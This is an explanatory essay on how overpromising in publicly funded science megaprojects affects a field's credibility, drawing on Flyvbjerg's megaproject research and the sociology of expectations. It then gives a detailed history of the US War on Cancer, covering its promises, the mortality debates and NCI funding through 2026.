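# How overpromising in publicly funded science megaprojects affected the credibility of their fields

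## What science megaprojects promise, and how a field can lose credibility

In 1990 President George H. W. Bush proclaimed the Decade of the Brain, and its targets included stopping or curing Alzheimer's disease. Almost 25 years later, *The role of expectations, hype and ethics in neuroimaging and neuromodulation futures* (Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, 2014) noted that researchers had still not quite met those targets, but that the attention and money had left neuroscientists much better placed to pursue them.

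Governments have funded many large research projects because of such promises. Three of the best known are the US War on Cancer, which began in 1971, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s, and the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013. Critics of all three have argued that the broken promises hurt whole fields as well as the projects themselves, but this causal claim is hard to check. Governments that now fund programmes to test the safety of AI systems have a practical reason to want to know whether it is true.

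### Terms

A science megaproject is a research programme with one public mission, a budget of hundreds of millions or more, and a life of about a decade or longer. The usual threshold in construction is higher. Bent Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, uses the word for ventures that typically cost a billion dollars or more, though he includes big science and particle accelerators.

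An overpromise is a public claim about what a project will deliver, and by when, that the evidence of the time did not support. A bold claim need not be an overpromise. When President Kennedy asked Congress in 1961 to pay for a Moon landing, the technology did not yet exist, but Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen point out that he was well informed about its potential. A missed target doesn't prove an overpromise either, since sound forecasts sometimes fail. People tend to start talking of "hype" only after the disappointment, so hindsight can bias their judgment. A critic of the neuroscientist Henry Markram's 2009 promise to simulate a human brain within ten years has to judge it by what neuroscientists knew in 2009. Motive is not part of the definition, so a sincere claim can still be an overpromise.

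Field credibility is how readily funders, other scientists and the public believe what a field's scientists say about its future. It is narrower than trust in science. Someone may accept everything neuroscientists publish about neurons and still discount their predictions of what the field will achieve in the next ten years.

### Who stops believing, and in what

Funders, other scientists and the public can lose belief in a field separately. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) looked at how belief had changed in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissue into people. In the early 1990s, a leading British company in the field expected to start clinical trials in 1996. Nearly all the researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives whom Brown and Michael later interviewed looked back on such hopes as naive.

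Brown and Michael used the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough" to explain who had believed what. People who do the research have strong doubts because they know how easily an experiment could have turned out differently. So do outsiders who back a competing technique or object on moral grounds. Doubt is weakest in the middle, among people who use the findings without producing them, and most funders presumably belong there. If the pattern holds for megaprojects, scientists close to the work should object early, while funders should go on believing for longer and then lose more confidence. The evidence is thin, though, and Brown and Michael themselves called their interviews a small snapshot.

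Those interviews also suggest that patients who gave up on animal organs moved their hopes to stem cell research, so medical research as a whole seems to have lost little credibility. The chair of a British kidney patients' organisation said that patients no longer expected animal organs in the foreseeable future and thought stem cell research had overtaken them. A kidney surgeon who had watched the hopes for animal organs collapse did not expect stem cells to face the same level of obstacles, but a biotechnology researcher did.

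Damage to a project is fairly easy to see in a smaller budget, new leaders, reduced goals or early closure. Damage to a field falls on people who had no part in the project, such as a laboratory that can no longer win grants because reviewers associate its subject with somebody else's failure. Hydrogen technology is a possible case. Bakker and Budde, in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, describe a research community that, after ten years of hype, found it hard to raise money, especially from private sources, and blamed its own earlier overpromising. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012), which covers the same episode, adds that the disappointment did most harm where high expectations had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. A megaproject usually brings such commitments, so it may protect its field for years after people have stopped believing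 in it.

### Why large projects overpromise

Most of the numbers come from Flyvbjerg, who has spent decades comparing planners' forecasts with results. He reports that nine out of ten megaprojects cost more than planned, and that overruns of up to 50 percent after inflation are common. On average, rail projects cost 44.7 percent more than forecast and attracted 51.4 percent less demand. Road projects cost an average of 20.4 percent more, and half of their traffic forecasts were wrong by more than 20 percent. He calls this pattern of repeated overspending and delay the "iron law of megaprojects."

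Flyvbjerg also estimates that only about one megaproject in a thousand succeeds on cost, schedule and benefits together, because roughly one in ten succeeds on each. This estimate is probably too low, because multiplying the three chances assumes they are independent, and he himself says delays cause both overruns and benefit shortfalls. Projects that finish on time should therefore do better than average on cost and benefits.

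The figures come mostly from infrastructure, which is a bigger difficulty for anyone interested in research. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, focused on transport but maintained that the same problems affect aerospace projects, IT systems and weapons. The most recent dataset, in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), is much broader. It covers the costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types, with average overruns ranging from 1 percent for solar farms to 233 percent for nuclear waste storage. None of the 23 types is scientific research. Aerospace is perhaps the nearest. Its 97 projects overran by 60 percent on average, and 42 percent of them went more than 50 percent over budget.

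Even a separate category for research projects would settle only the question of cost. Anyone can compare a railway's passenger numbers with the forecast, but a research project's first year of operation won't show whether it will lead to a promised cure for cancer. The infrastructure record is a good reason to expect research megaprojects to miss their budgets, but it is a weaker guide to how far they miss their scientific goals.

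Flyvbjerg gives two explanations for the errors. Optimism bias is the unconscious tendency to expect planned actions to turn out better than they do. In strategic misrepresentation, planners deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to get a project approved. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021), a consultant recalls asking an engineer why his cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

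The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disagreed with Flyvbjerg about whether optimism or deliberate misrepresentation matters more. In a 2003 exchange, Flyvbjerg argued that Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts. He reasoned in part that honest optimists should learn from decades of overruns. Kahneman and Lovallo replied that there are several reasons to doubt that even experts learn this way. By Flyvbjerg's account, the two sides later agreed that both biases operate and that their relative importance depends on the pressure. Optimism explains most of the error when the stakes are low, as in a laboratory experiment, but misrepresentation probably explains more when a minister must have a certain project, although optimism still contributes.

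In any particular case it may be impossible to tell the two apart. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), Flyvbjerg and Sunstein suspect that motivated reasoning often plays a large role, with planners coming to sincerely believe the estimates that suit them. This is a good reason to judge an overpromise by the evidence available at the time and not by the state of mind of whoever made it.

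Competition makes overpromising worse, whichever bias causes it. A funder that picks the proposals that look best on paper will tend to pick those with the largest errors in their own favour, a process Flyvbjerg calls "survival of the unfittest". His examples are bridges and tunnels, but the same applies to a contest for one enormous research grant, where the winner is quite likely to have promised too much even if most entrants were careful.

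A megaproject can have a bold goal and still be budgeted cautiously, as Apollo was. NASA's engineers first estimated that the programme would cost $10 billion. They raised the estimate to $13 billion after the agency's leadership told them they were assuming that everything would work. The leadership then asked Congress for $20 billion and got it. Flyvbjerg considers this margin the most important reason why Apollo came in on budget.

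### Promises as part of how research works

Flyvbjerg treats a false forecast as a fault in planning. However, sociologists of expectations, a group that formed in the 1990s, argue that scientists need promises to organise research, because nobody can yet demonstrate the value of a technology that does not exist. A shared picture of the future helps researchers decide what to work on, gives funders a reason to pay and brings in collaborators from other disciplines. It also attracts rivals, who respond with promises of their own.

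*Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) sets out the usual sequence, which the sociologist Harro van Lente described as a promise-requirement cycle. Researchers make a promise that earns them credibility, money and some years of protection. They are then required to show a result. The result can be far from the original promise, but the cycle ends if it does not persuade funders to pay for another round.

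Audétat argues that since about 2000 these cycles have grown into a "regime of promising", which depends on competitive grants, growing numbers of applicants and media demand for breakthroughs. He cites the EU's Flagship scheme, in which the Human Brain Project and research on the material graphene were each granted about a billion euros after what he calls campaigns of promising.

Some older evidence suggests that funding conditions affect how much scientists promise. Audétat recounts Ulrike Felt's study of how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductivity between 1987 and 1989. American newspapers ran stories of technological dreams and a race with Japan. Swiss, German and Austrian papers kept more to the technical details, even though an IBM laboratory in Zurich had made a key discovery. Felt's explanation was that American universities knew they depended on public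 money and so needed public support. She also found that this branch of physics was under severe financial pressure, and that its scientists hoped visibility would help them negotiate with funders.

Sociologists disagree about what happens after a promise fails. Brown and Michael write that failed expectations have in some cases severely damaged the credibility of professions, institutions and industries. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen list several harms: lost trust, damaged reputations, less funding, and harm to patients who had believed in a treatment. Audétat thinks that usually nothing very bad happens. Nobody has to answer for the promise, and the field loses attention, money and enthusiasm but seldom disappears. These judgements are based on well-known examples and don't show how often each outcome occurs.

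### The case for promising too much

Some people defend overpromising on the grounds that if planners told the truth, nobody would approve anything ambitious, and society would lose the good projects along with the bad. The economist Albert Hirschman made the classic version of this argument in 1967, calling it the principle of the "Hiding Hand". He argued that planners underestimate a project's difficulties but also underestimate their own ingenuity. They therefore start projects they would otherwise have avoided, then find ways to solve the problems, often with better results than they had planned. The equivalent claim for research is that a promise to cure a disease may pay for valuable biology that no modest proposal could have funded. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen's account of the Decade of the Brain fits this claim quite well.

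Hirschman based his Hiding Hand principle on 11 projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested it on 2,062 and found that the benevolent version was rare. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg 2018) puts the figure at one project in five; in the other four, unexpected benefits did not make up for unexpected costs. Lavagnon Ika, one of Flyvbjerg's critics, got the opposite ranking from a survey of World Bank supervisors about 161 projects. High costs and low benefits occurred together in only 3 percent of them, and the Hiding Hand was four times as common. Flyvbjerg objected that Ika had relied on supervisors' memories of their own projects, and had counted four points of a seven-point scale as success and only three as failure. These objections are serious, and even at face value, Ika's results show the Hiding Hand in only about one project in eight, too few to support a general principle.

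The appeal to wider benefits is a stronger defence for research than for railways, however. Flyvbjerg dismisses it by citing a review in which wider benefits, where they existed, typically added 10 to 20 percent to a transport project's other benefits. There is no reason to expect the same figure in science, where by-products such as methods, data and trained people may be most of what a project leaves behind.

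Flyvbjerg's other replies apply better to science. He argues that an inflated promise can take money from a more honest and more useful proposal, and that in a democracy officials should not mislead the parliament that votes the funds. He also says exaggeration is unnecessary, because some ambitious projects have met their budgets without it. Saraga's *Big Science* offers an example of candour, praising the CERN physicist John Ellis for writing in 2007 that failing to find the Higgs boson would be more interesting than finding it. But Ellis wrote this a year before the new accelerator was due to open, when governments had already committed the money, so the episode cannot show that candour would have won it.

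### How to test the causal claim

Suppose a project breaks its promise and grants to its field fall by 30 percent over the next five years. If grants to similar fields fall by 25 percent over the same period, the broken promise can account for at most about five points of the drop, assuming the fields would otherwise have moved together. That assumption can fail when hope moves from one field to another, as it did from animal organs to stem cells in the xenotransplantation interviews. Using stem cell research as the comparison would count that shift twice, as a loss to one field and a gain to the other, and so exaggerate the damage.

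Money is only one of the outcomes to track, and each has its own trap.

| Outcome | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Later funding | Grants to the field outside the project, before and after the failure | Long-term commitments can hide a loss of belief for years |
| Trust | Whether funders and the public believe the field's new forecasts | Surveys mostly ask about scientists in general |
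| Dissent | Open letters, resignations and refusals to take part, with their dates | Critics may be competing for the same money |

Dates matter most when judging scientists' dissent, because those who protested before a project failed cannot have been reacting to the failure. Their protest may still show that the project promised too much from the start.

Besides overpromising, there are three main possible explanations for a field's decline. Funders may have left for a better technology, whatever the field had promised. Hydrogen researchers lost support when hopes for electric cars were high, so this could explain their decline even though they felt that overpromising was to blame. The economy may have worsened, in which case other fields should have suffered at about the same time. Or the managers may have run the project badly, so that funders lost faith in them rather than in the science.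 This last explanation is hard to separate from overpromising, because an impossible target can make a project unmanageable.

A lack of money may also lead a field to overpromise. The physicists Felt describes were short of money before they sought publicity. If underfunded fields promise more, they may stay underfunded afterwards for the same reasons as before. The best evidence against all of these alternatives would be a record of funders or reviewers rejecting unrelated work in the field and citing the broken promise as their reason.

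A careful test can still mislead if its cases are badly chosen. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein point out that a study of successful entrepreneurs might find that nearly all were optimistic, but this would prove nothing, because the failed ones may have been just as optimistic. Hirschman was open to this criticism because he emphasised unexpected successes. Studying only famous failures is the same mistake in reverse, since a project often becomes famous because people think it harmed its field. Comparisons with the Human Genome Project and the graphene programme, which have better reputations, correct some of this bias. They still leave out large projects that overpromised and disappointed their funders but did no lasting harm to anyone's credibility, which are the cases most likely to be missing from the record.

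## The War on Cancer, 1971 to 2026

The War on Cancer is the popular name for the expansion of US cancer research that began when President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971. The phrase came from news reports and debates and was never the name of an official programme, according to Science's *Cancer Research and The $90 Billion Metaphor* (2011). Most of the money has gone through the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the largest institute in the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research.

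### Lasker's campaign

Mary Lasker, a philanthropist and the widow of an advertising executive, had lobbied for cancer research since the 1940s. She and her allies took over a small physicians' society, renamed it the American Cancer Society and turned it towards fundraising and lobbying. The National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* credits their lobbying with much of the rise in NCI's budget, from $1.75 million in 1946 to $110 million in 1961. Growth then slowed, and NCI's share of the NIH budget fell from 19 percent in 1961 to 14 percent in 1971, according to *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie, 1971), a briefing paper for Congress.

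Lasker took her next idea from a 1968 book by the physician Solomon Garb, who wanted the government to pursue a cancer cure as it had pursued spaceflight. *Cancer Crusade*, by the policy analyst Richard Rettig (1977), is the fullest account of what followed. In December 1969, five months after the first Moon landing, a committee formed by Lasker's circle bought a full page in the *New York Times* under the headline "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." The advertisement quoted Sidney Farber, whose drug treatments had produced remissions in children with leukaemia. He said that "we are so close to a cure for cancer" and that only will, money and planning were missing.

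Lasker also persuaded Senator Ralph Yarborough to set up a panel of consultants, and she chose many of its 26 members. By Rettig's account, the organisers picked enough veterans of her earlier campaigns to guarantee the outcome, and enough Republican businessmen to forestall opposition from the White House. Benno Schmidt, who ran a New York investment firm, chaired the panel. In December 1970 it recommended a national plan, an independent cancer agency modelled on NASA, and a budget of $400 million in 1972, rising to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976.

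The panel agreed on its recommendations almost two months before its scientists finished their part of the report. The scientists listed 22 promising areas in cancer biology and 23 in immunology, but acknowledged many gaps in knowledge. Critics noticed that the report's conclusions did not follow from its analysis. The panel also proposed removing NIH's largest institute from the agency without consulting NIH's leaders.

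In his State of the Union address on 22 January 1971, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million to fight cancer and for a national effort like the ones that had produced the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Much of the motive was political. Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible rival in the 1972 election, had taken over the panel's bill, and both parties wanted the credit. In April the advice columnist Ann Landers urged her readers to write to Congress, and about a quarter of a million did, according to a Retro Report documentary. The Senate passed its version 79 to 1, and the House passed its own 350 to 5.

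### What the Act changed

The National Cancer Act of 1971 authorised $1.59 billion over three years: $400 million, $500 million and $600 million for successive years, plus $90 million for cancer control programmes. These amounts were ceilings, and Congress still had to vote the money each year. Even so, NCI's entire appropriation for 1971 had been $230 million.

Under the Act, the president appointed NCI's director, who sent the institute's budget request straight to the White House. The health secretary and the head of NIH could comment on the request but could not change it. Jonathan Rhoads, a surgeon who had served on the panel, recalled in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991) that the request had previously passed through four or five levels of review, each with the power to cut it. A new three-person panel had to meet at least twelve times a year and report any delays to the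 president. The Act also provided for fifteen new research and treatment centres. But NCI stayed inside NIH, the main concession to the scientists who had opposed a separate agency.

The Act itself promised so little that nobody could have failed to deliver it. Congress found that new scientific leads, if pursued energetically, "may significantly advance the time" when better prevention and treatment would be available, but the Act did not promise a cure or set a date. Nixon was also more careful than his reputation suggests. In his May 1971 *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, he told Americans to "put on the armor of patience" for a wait of unknown length. When he signed the Act, he warned in his *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* that nobody could confidently predict the rate of progress. He did promise money, saying in remarks quoted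 on a National Cancer Institute anniversary page that Congress was totally committed to providing whatever funds the conquest of cancer needed.

Despite these cautions, Nixon's own comparison to the atomic bomb and the Moon landing implied a deadline, though he never gave one, because both projects had started with a known goal and finished within a few years.

### Where "cure by 1976" came from

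The most famous promise of the War on Cancer is a cure by the US bicentennial in 1976, but later writers credit it to different people. History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* (2021) attributes it to Nixon. An old NCI web page, *Hope and Promise Are Becoming More Real!*, says the goal when Nixon signed the National Cancer Act was a cure within five years. In *John Bailar's Righteous Attack on the "War on Cancer"*, the medical historian Barron Lerner mentions a prediction by "one oncologist". The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* comes closest to the truth by blaming the Act's most optimistic boosters.

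The earliest version in Rettig's history is the 1969 advertisement. Luke Quinn, a retired Air Force colonel who lobbied for Lasker and the American Cancer Society, wrote it and phrased the idea as a question: "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" Three months later, at Quinn's request, Representative John Rooney introduced a resolution declaring the conquest of cancer a national crusade "to be accomplished by 1976". In the same month, Yarborough announced that his panel would recommend how to cure the major forms of cancer by that year. Both houses adopted Rooney's resolution unanimously in the summer of 1970 (McKenzie puts its passage at the end of September). Congress therefore endorsed the 1976 date more than a year before it passed the Act, which did not include that date.

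Vincent DeVita, who directed NCI from 1980 to 1988, wrote in 1991 that the 1976 target date had appealed to lay advocates but was too optimistic, "and everyone knew that". But Rettig found nobody in Congress, NCI, the American Cancer Society or the panel who called the resolution preposterous at the time, and he noted that the scientific community was silent too. Scientists didn't invent the 1976 promise, but they let it stand while it helped raise money for their work.

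In Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* (1971), Frank Rauscher, a senior virologist at the National Cancer Institute who became its director the next year, called cutting cancer mortality by a third by 1980 a "very real" target. He also thought a two-thirds cut by 2000 was realistic.

Much of the optimism that winter came from Howard Temin and David Baltimore's discovery that certain tumour viruses carry an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. This explained how such a virus could permanently alter a cell's genes. If viruses caused human cancers, a drug that blocked the enzyme might treat them. But Temin told Newsweek that it would take "fantastic luck" for a useful therapy to come immediately, and another NCI scientist had already detected the same enzyme activity in normal human tissue. Rauscher's targets went well beyond this evidence, so they were overpromises in a way that the Act was not.

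### Early dissent

Most of the scientists who protested in 1970 and 1971 objected to the separate agency. Robert Marston, the director of NIH, welcomed more money for cancer but argued that cancer research depended on virologists, immunologists and cell biologists in other institutes. He also warned that doubling the budget in a year would overload laboratories and trained staff. His predecessor, James Shannon, complained of science policy made by "uncritical zealots" and "rapacious empire builders". Both men had reason to defend NIH's territory. But only five members of Schmidt's own panel favoured a separate agency when he first asked them, and he persuaded the rest within three weeks.

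Sol Spiegelman, a geneticist at Columbia University, attacked the promise itself in Time's *The Politics of Cancer*, published in mid-1971. He said that trying to cure cancer then might be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of motion. (The National Library of Medicine's version has the laws of gravity, but Time printed the remark during the debate.) Physicists had understood nuclear fission before anyone set out to build a bomb, but cancer researchers had no comparable knowledge to work from. Spiegelman was not pessimistic about the science, and was measuring Temin's enzyme in leukaemia patients. Arthur Upton, NCI's director in the late 1970s, later gave much the same explanation when asked why the War on Cancer was slower than Apollo.

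Schmidt seems to have agreed with more of this than his critics realised. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible* quotes him recalling in 1995 that the panel had known it needed basic research before it could hope for cures. As first chairman of the president's new cancer panel, he said the programme was "not in search of a magic bullet", according to the President's Cancer Panel's *Reflections On the 50th Anniversary of the National Cancer Act*. Lasker was less patient. When James Holland, a leukaemia specialist on the panel, told her the country needed more basic science, she replied, "Don't tell me about basic science."

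This history only partly fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the people closest to the research have strong doubts. Spiegelman and Temin were cautious, but Farber and Rauscher knew the work as well as anyone and were among the most hopeful.

### The verdicts of the mid-1970s

In May 1975 CBS News reported that the American Cancer Society was answering charges that the war had been wasteful and ineffective. In August an NBC reporter said there was "little tangible to show for the money". Rauscher's progress report that year was titled *Cancer Program is Well Underway*.

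More specific criticism came from inside NCI. The institute and the American Cancer Society had started a project to offer 270,000 women aged 35 to 74 free annual mammograms for five years. In January 1976 John Bailar, a physician and statistician who was NCI's deputy associate director for cancer control, argued in a medical journal that nobody had shown a benefit for women under 50 and that the radiation might cause some cancers. The next year another researcher reported that 66 women had had mastectomies after screening although they did not have cancer.

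Bailar was criticising harm that the programme might be doing at the time. The television verdicts were premature because a treatment discovered in 1972 would probably still have been in trials three years later, and no research programme could have changed national death rates that quickly. People who had heard that a cure was due in 1976 naturally judged the programme by that date.

### Measuring progress

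A fairer judgement needs a measure that works over decades. Cancer deaths per head of population are a flawed measure because cancer kills old people far more often than young people. The rate therefore rises as a country ages, even if the risk at each age stays the same.

Suppose that cancer kills 50 of every 100,000 young people each year and 1,000 of every 100,000 old people. If the old are 10 percent of the population, the crude death rate is:

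0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145 per 100,000

If the old grow to 20 percent of the population, it becomes:

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 240 per 100,000

The crude rate has risen by about two-thirds, though a person of any given age is exactly as likely to die of cancer as before. Age-adjusted mortality removes this effect by applying one standard age structure to every year. With the old fixed at 10 percent of the population, the rate in the example is 145 in both years.

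The choice of standard population makes little difference when all age groups follow the same trend, but it can reverse the direction of the adjusted rate when they don't. Suppose the death rate falls from 50 to 40 among the young and rises from 1,000 to 1,050 among the old. If the old make up 10 percent of the standard population, the adjusted rate falls from 145 to 141. If they make up 20 percent, it rises from 240 to 242.

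American death rates diverged in this way. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) found that between 1970 and 1994 cancer mortality fell by about 25 percent among people under 55 and rose by 15 to 20 percent among older people. The paper used the 1990 population as its standard and pointed out that health officials and the American Cancer Society had recently presented figures adjusted to the younger populations of 1940 and 1970, which made the trend look better.

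Supporters of the War on Cancer often prefer to measure its progress by survival rates. Nixon wrote in 1991 that five-year survival had risen from 40 percent to more than 50 percent since 1970. But survival rates can rise even if no one lives longer. If doctors find a tumour two years earlier and the patient dies on the same date, the recorded survival time is two years longer. Screening also finds tumours that would never have killed the patient, and counting these harmless cases raises the survival rate. Reported cases of prostate cancer doubled between 1974 and 1990 as a new blood test spread, with no visible effect on deaths. Bailar based his case on death records because they are harder to distort.

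### Bailar's papers and the replies

In 1986, after leaving NCI, Bailar published "Progress against Cancer?" with Elaine Smith in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Using national data from 1950 to 1982, they found that the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined had risen almost 9 percent between 1962 and 1982, from 170.2 to 185.1 per 100,000. They concluded that the country was losing the war, and called some 35 years of work focused largely on treatment "a qualified failure". They wanted more of the effort to go into prevention.

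Cancer specialists reacted angrily. Lerner records that they called the findings "erroneous" and even "reprehensible", though one San Diego oncologist thought the article a public service. They also raised more substantive objections, arguing that doctors had not yet put recent discoveries into practice, that a single figure for all cancers was meaningless, and that age adjustment misleads when age groups follow different trends.

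DeVita, who ran NCI at the time, still made the first of these arguments in 1991. He wrote that better treatments for breast and colorectal cancer had been slow to affect national mortality because advances take a long time to spread through the medical system. He also said NCI had told Congress in the early 1980s that it was already paying for a great deal of basic research on prevention, and that "it was called molecular biology".

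The point about delay was reasonable for research done after 1971, but a poor defence of 35 years of treatment research. Bailar defended combining all cancers because a single figure stops either side from picking the cancers that suit its case. He was right, but the total depends heavily on lung cancer. According to McKenzie, male deaths from lung cancer had increased more than fifteenfold in 40 years, mainly because of cigarettes smoked decades earlier. The rising death rate therefore showed that Americans were not winning against cancer, but not that NCI had wasted its money.

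The Senate asked NCI to convene a committee on how to measure progress, and the committee reported in 1990. It recommended tracking direct measures such as mortality, incidence and survival; early signs of change such as falling tobacco use; and new knowledge that might pay off later. It treated the direct measures as central, which largely favored Bailar's position. Including new knowledge gave NCI something to report in years when deaths had not fallen.

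Bailar returned to the subject in 1997 with Heather Gornik, a medical student. They found that age-adjusted cancer mortality had risen from 189.6 per 100,000 in 1970 to a peak of 203.0 in 1991, then fallen to 200.9 in 1994. (These figures aren't comparable with those in the 1986 paper, which used a different standard population. The rate for 1982 is 185.1 in the earlier paper and works out at about 196 in the later one.) They credited most of the improvement to less smoking, earlier detection and falling incidence of some cancers, and described the effect of new treatments on mortality as "largely disappointing".

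Bailar and Gornik acknowledged some successes. Death rates from the main childhood cancers had halved since the 1970s, entirely because of better treatment. But only 1,699 of the 529,904 Americans who died of cancer in 1993 were under 15, so even a complete cure for childhood cancer would hardly have changed the national figure. They also correctly expected the decline in overall cancer death rates to continue, because smoking had been falling for decades.

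They wanted to move money from treatment to prevention, but admitted that researchers did not yet know how to prevent most cancers. The University of Chicago Chronicle's *Researchers call for major shift in cancer research* (1997) quotes their warning that prevention would probably be harder and more expensive than treatment.

### Later targets

Missing the 1976 date did not stop officials and scientists from setting new ones.

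| Announced | Goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1970, Congress | Conquer cancer by 1976 | The death rate was still rising |
| 1971, Rauscher | Cut mortality by a third by 1980 and two-thirds by 2000 | The rate rose until 1991 |
| Mid-1980s, NCI | Halve mortality by 2000 | The rate had fallen only slightly by 2000 |
| 2003, NCI director Andrew von Eschenbach | End suffering and death from cancer by 2015 | Almost 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015 |
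| 2016, Cancer MoonShot 2020, a private coalition separate from the federal Moonshot | An effective vaccine-based immunotherapy by 2020 | No vaccine worked against cancer in general by 2020 |
| 2016, federal Cancer Moonshot | Make ten years' progress in five | No agreed measure could settle it |
| 2022, relaunched Moonshot | Cut the age-adjusted death rate by at least half in 25 years | Due in 2047 |

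The National Cancer Institute's published objective for 2000 was to halve cancer mortality, but the National Academies' *The Struggle Against Cancer* describes the goal as halving incidence.

Von Eschenbach's 2015 goal is the hardest to defend, because by 2003 three decades of evidence had shown that cancer is many diseases and that progress against them is slow. He was also the head of the institute, so the goal could not be blamed on an outside lobbyist. Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016) reports a similar prediction from 2015, when Gary Gilliland, the president of the Fred Hutchinson cancer centre in Seattle, said it was plausible that there would be curative therapies for most if not all human cancers within ten years. In 2025, at the end of that period, more than 600,000 Americans died of cancer.

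The politicians behind the federal Moonshot also mixed caution with grand language. Barack Obama hoped that America would cure cancer "once and for all". Joe Biden, who led the effort as vice president, said that new treatments might control the disease without curing it. The target Biden set as president in 2022, to halve the cancer death rate in 25 years, is the most careful of the series because it uses a standard measure and a realistic timeframe. It is still ambitious, since it requires a fall of about 2.7 percent a year, roughly twice the average pace since 1991.

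### Why deaths fell

The cancer death rate has been falling since it peaked in 1991. By about 2013 it was 20 percent below the peak. In its statistics for 2026, the American Cancer Society reports that the 2023 rate was 34 percent below the peak and estimates that the decline has prevented about 4.8 million deaths. The society credits less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment.

Reduced smoking probably accounts for the largest part of the decline in cancer deaths, at least in the early years. Otis Brawley, then the American Cancer Society's chief medical officer, said that the National Cancer Act may have had less to do with the decline than the Surgeon General's 1964 announcement that tobacco causes lung cancer. Schmidt's panel had estimated in 1970 that 15 percent of all cancer deaths would disappear if Americans stopped smoking. That forecast was more solid than anything the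 panel said about cures.

Screening has clearly helped with cervical and colorectal cancer. The benefit of mammography is less certain. In the early 1990s, breast cancer deaths fell among white women but not among Black women, although both groups were having more mammograms.

The case for treatment has become stronger since Bailar and Gornik wrote. About 80 percent of children with the most common form of leukaemia were surviving by 2011. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, says that doctors can now cure more than half of cases of metastatic melanoma, once among the deadliest cancers, and that a third of all cancer patients receive some form of immunotherapy. The hospital made these claims on a page that also asks for donations, so they may be optimistic. The change is still real, and it grew out of the kind of basic research that Spiegelman thought had to come first.

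### The institute's money

For most of the period, broken promises did not reduce NCI's budget. The table gives its appropriation in selected years, converted to 2025 dollars with the consumer price index.

| Fiscal year | NCI appropriation | In 2025 dollars | Share of NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $111 million | $1.2 billion | 19% |
| 1971 | $230 million | $1.8 billion | 14% |
| 1980 | $1.0 billion | $3.9 billion | 29% |
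| 1991 | $1.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 21% |
| 2003 | $4.6 billion | $8.0 billion | 17% |
| 2011 | $5.1 billion | $7.2 billion | 16% |
| 2025 | $7.2 billion | $7.2 billion | 15% |

Between 1971 and 1980, prices doubled but NCI's budget more than quadrupled, with no cut in 1976, the year of the missed deadline. The National Library of Medicine states that spending under the Act barely kept up with inflation in the 1970s, which is too pessimistic for the decade as a whole.

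The 1980s look more like a penalty. NCI's budget grew by only about 4 percent after inflation between 1980 and 1991, while the NIH budget as a whole grew by almost half. Disappointment with the War on Cancer may have contributed, but the slowdown started several years before Bailar and Smith's 1986 paper. AIDS also emerged in that decade and needed a large research programme, and NCI's share of the NIH budget had been unusually high to begin with. Budget totals alone can't separate these explanations.

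Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, and NCI's funding rose as well. Later increases did not keep up with inflation, so NCI's 2025 budget was about 10 percent smaller in real terms than its 2003 budget.

The most serious threat to NCI's funding came in 2025, when the Trump administration proposed cutting its budget by about 37 percent, to about $4.5 billion, for the following year. The administration also proposed cutting NIH as a whole by about 40 percent, so it was not singling out cancer research for its record. Congress refused and early in 2026 gave NCI about $7.35 billion, slightly more than before.

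### Why the funding survived

Missing a deadline for a cure did not make voters less afraid of cancer. Patients and their families still wanted something done about the disease, and even if they were angry with researchers, they had nobody else to turn to. Time remarked in 1971 that few members of Congress would publicly oppose spending aimed at a cure, and this has remained true.

The Act also created institutions that were hard to dismantle. By 2016 there were 69 NCI-designated cancer centres across the country, and each gave some members of Congress a local reason to protect the budget. Rauscher said in 1991 that the centres and their outreach programmes brought good care within 100 miles of home for 85 percent of Americans. Hydrogen researchers lacked such stable institutions when their own hype collapsed.

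NCI also produced scientific results, though not the ones its supporters had promised. In 1976, the year a cure was supposed to arrive, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues published evidence that led scientists to understand that normal genes can turn into cancer-causing ones. DeVita estimated that at one point in the 1980s NCI received about a quarter of the NIH budget but paid for half of all molecular biology research in the United States. Work on cancer viruses also gave scientists a head start on AIDS. Members of Congress who were unhappy about the death rate could still see that the money had produced useful research.

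By 1993, according to the National Academies, Congress appeared dissatisfied with progress in the war on cancer, even though advances in molecular biology had impressed it. It responded by giving the National Cancer Institute (NCI) more detailed orders, requiring it to expand research on breast, prostate and other cancers and to reserve money for cancer control. NCI kept its budget but lost some freedom to decide how to spend it.

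Lasker herself may have suffered more. The National Library of Medicine concludes that by suggesting cancer could be conquered within years, she weakened her own political influence and contributed to growing public scepticism about medical science. It offers no measurements to support the claim about scepticism, and many other things influence trust in scientists.

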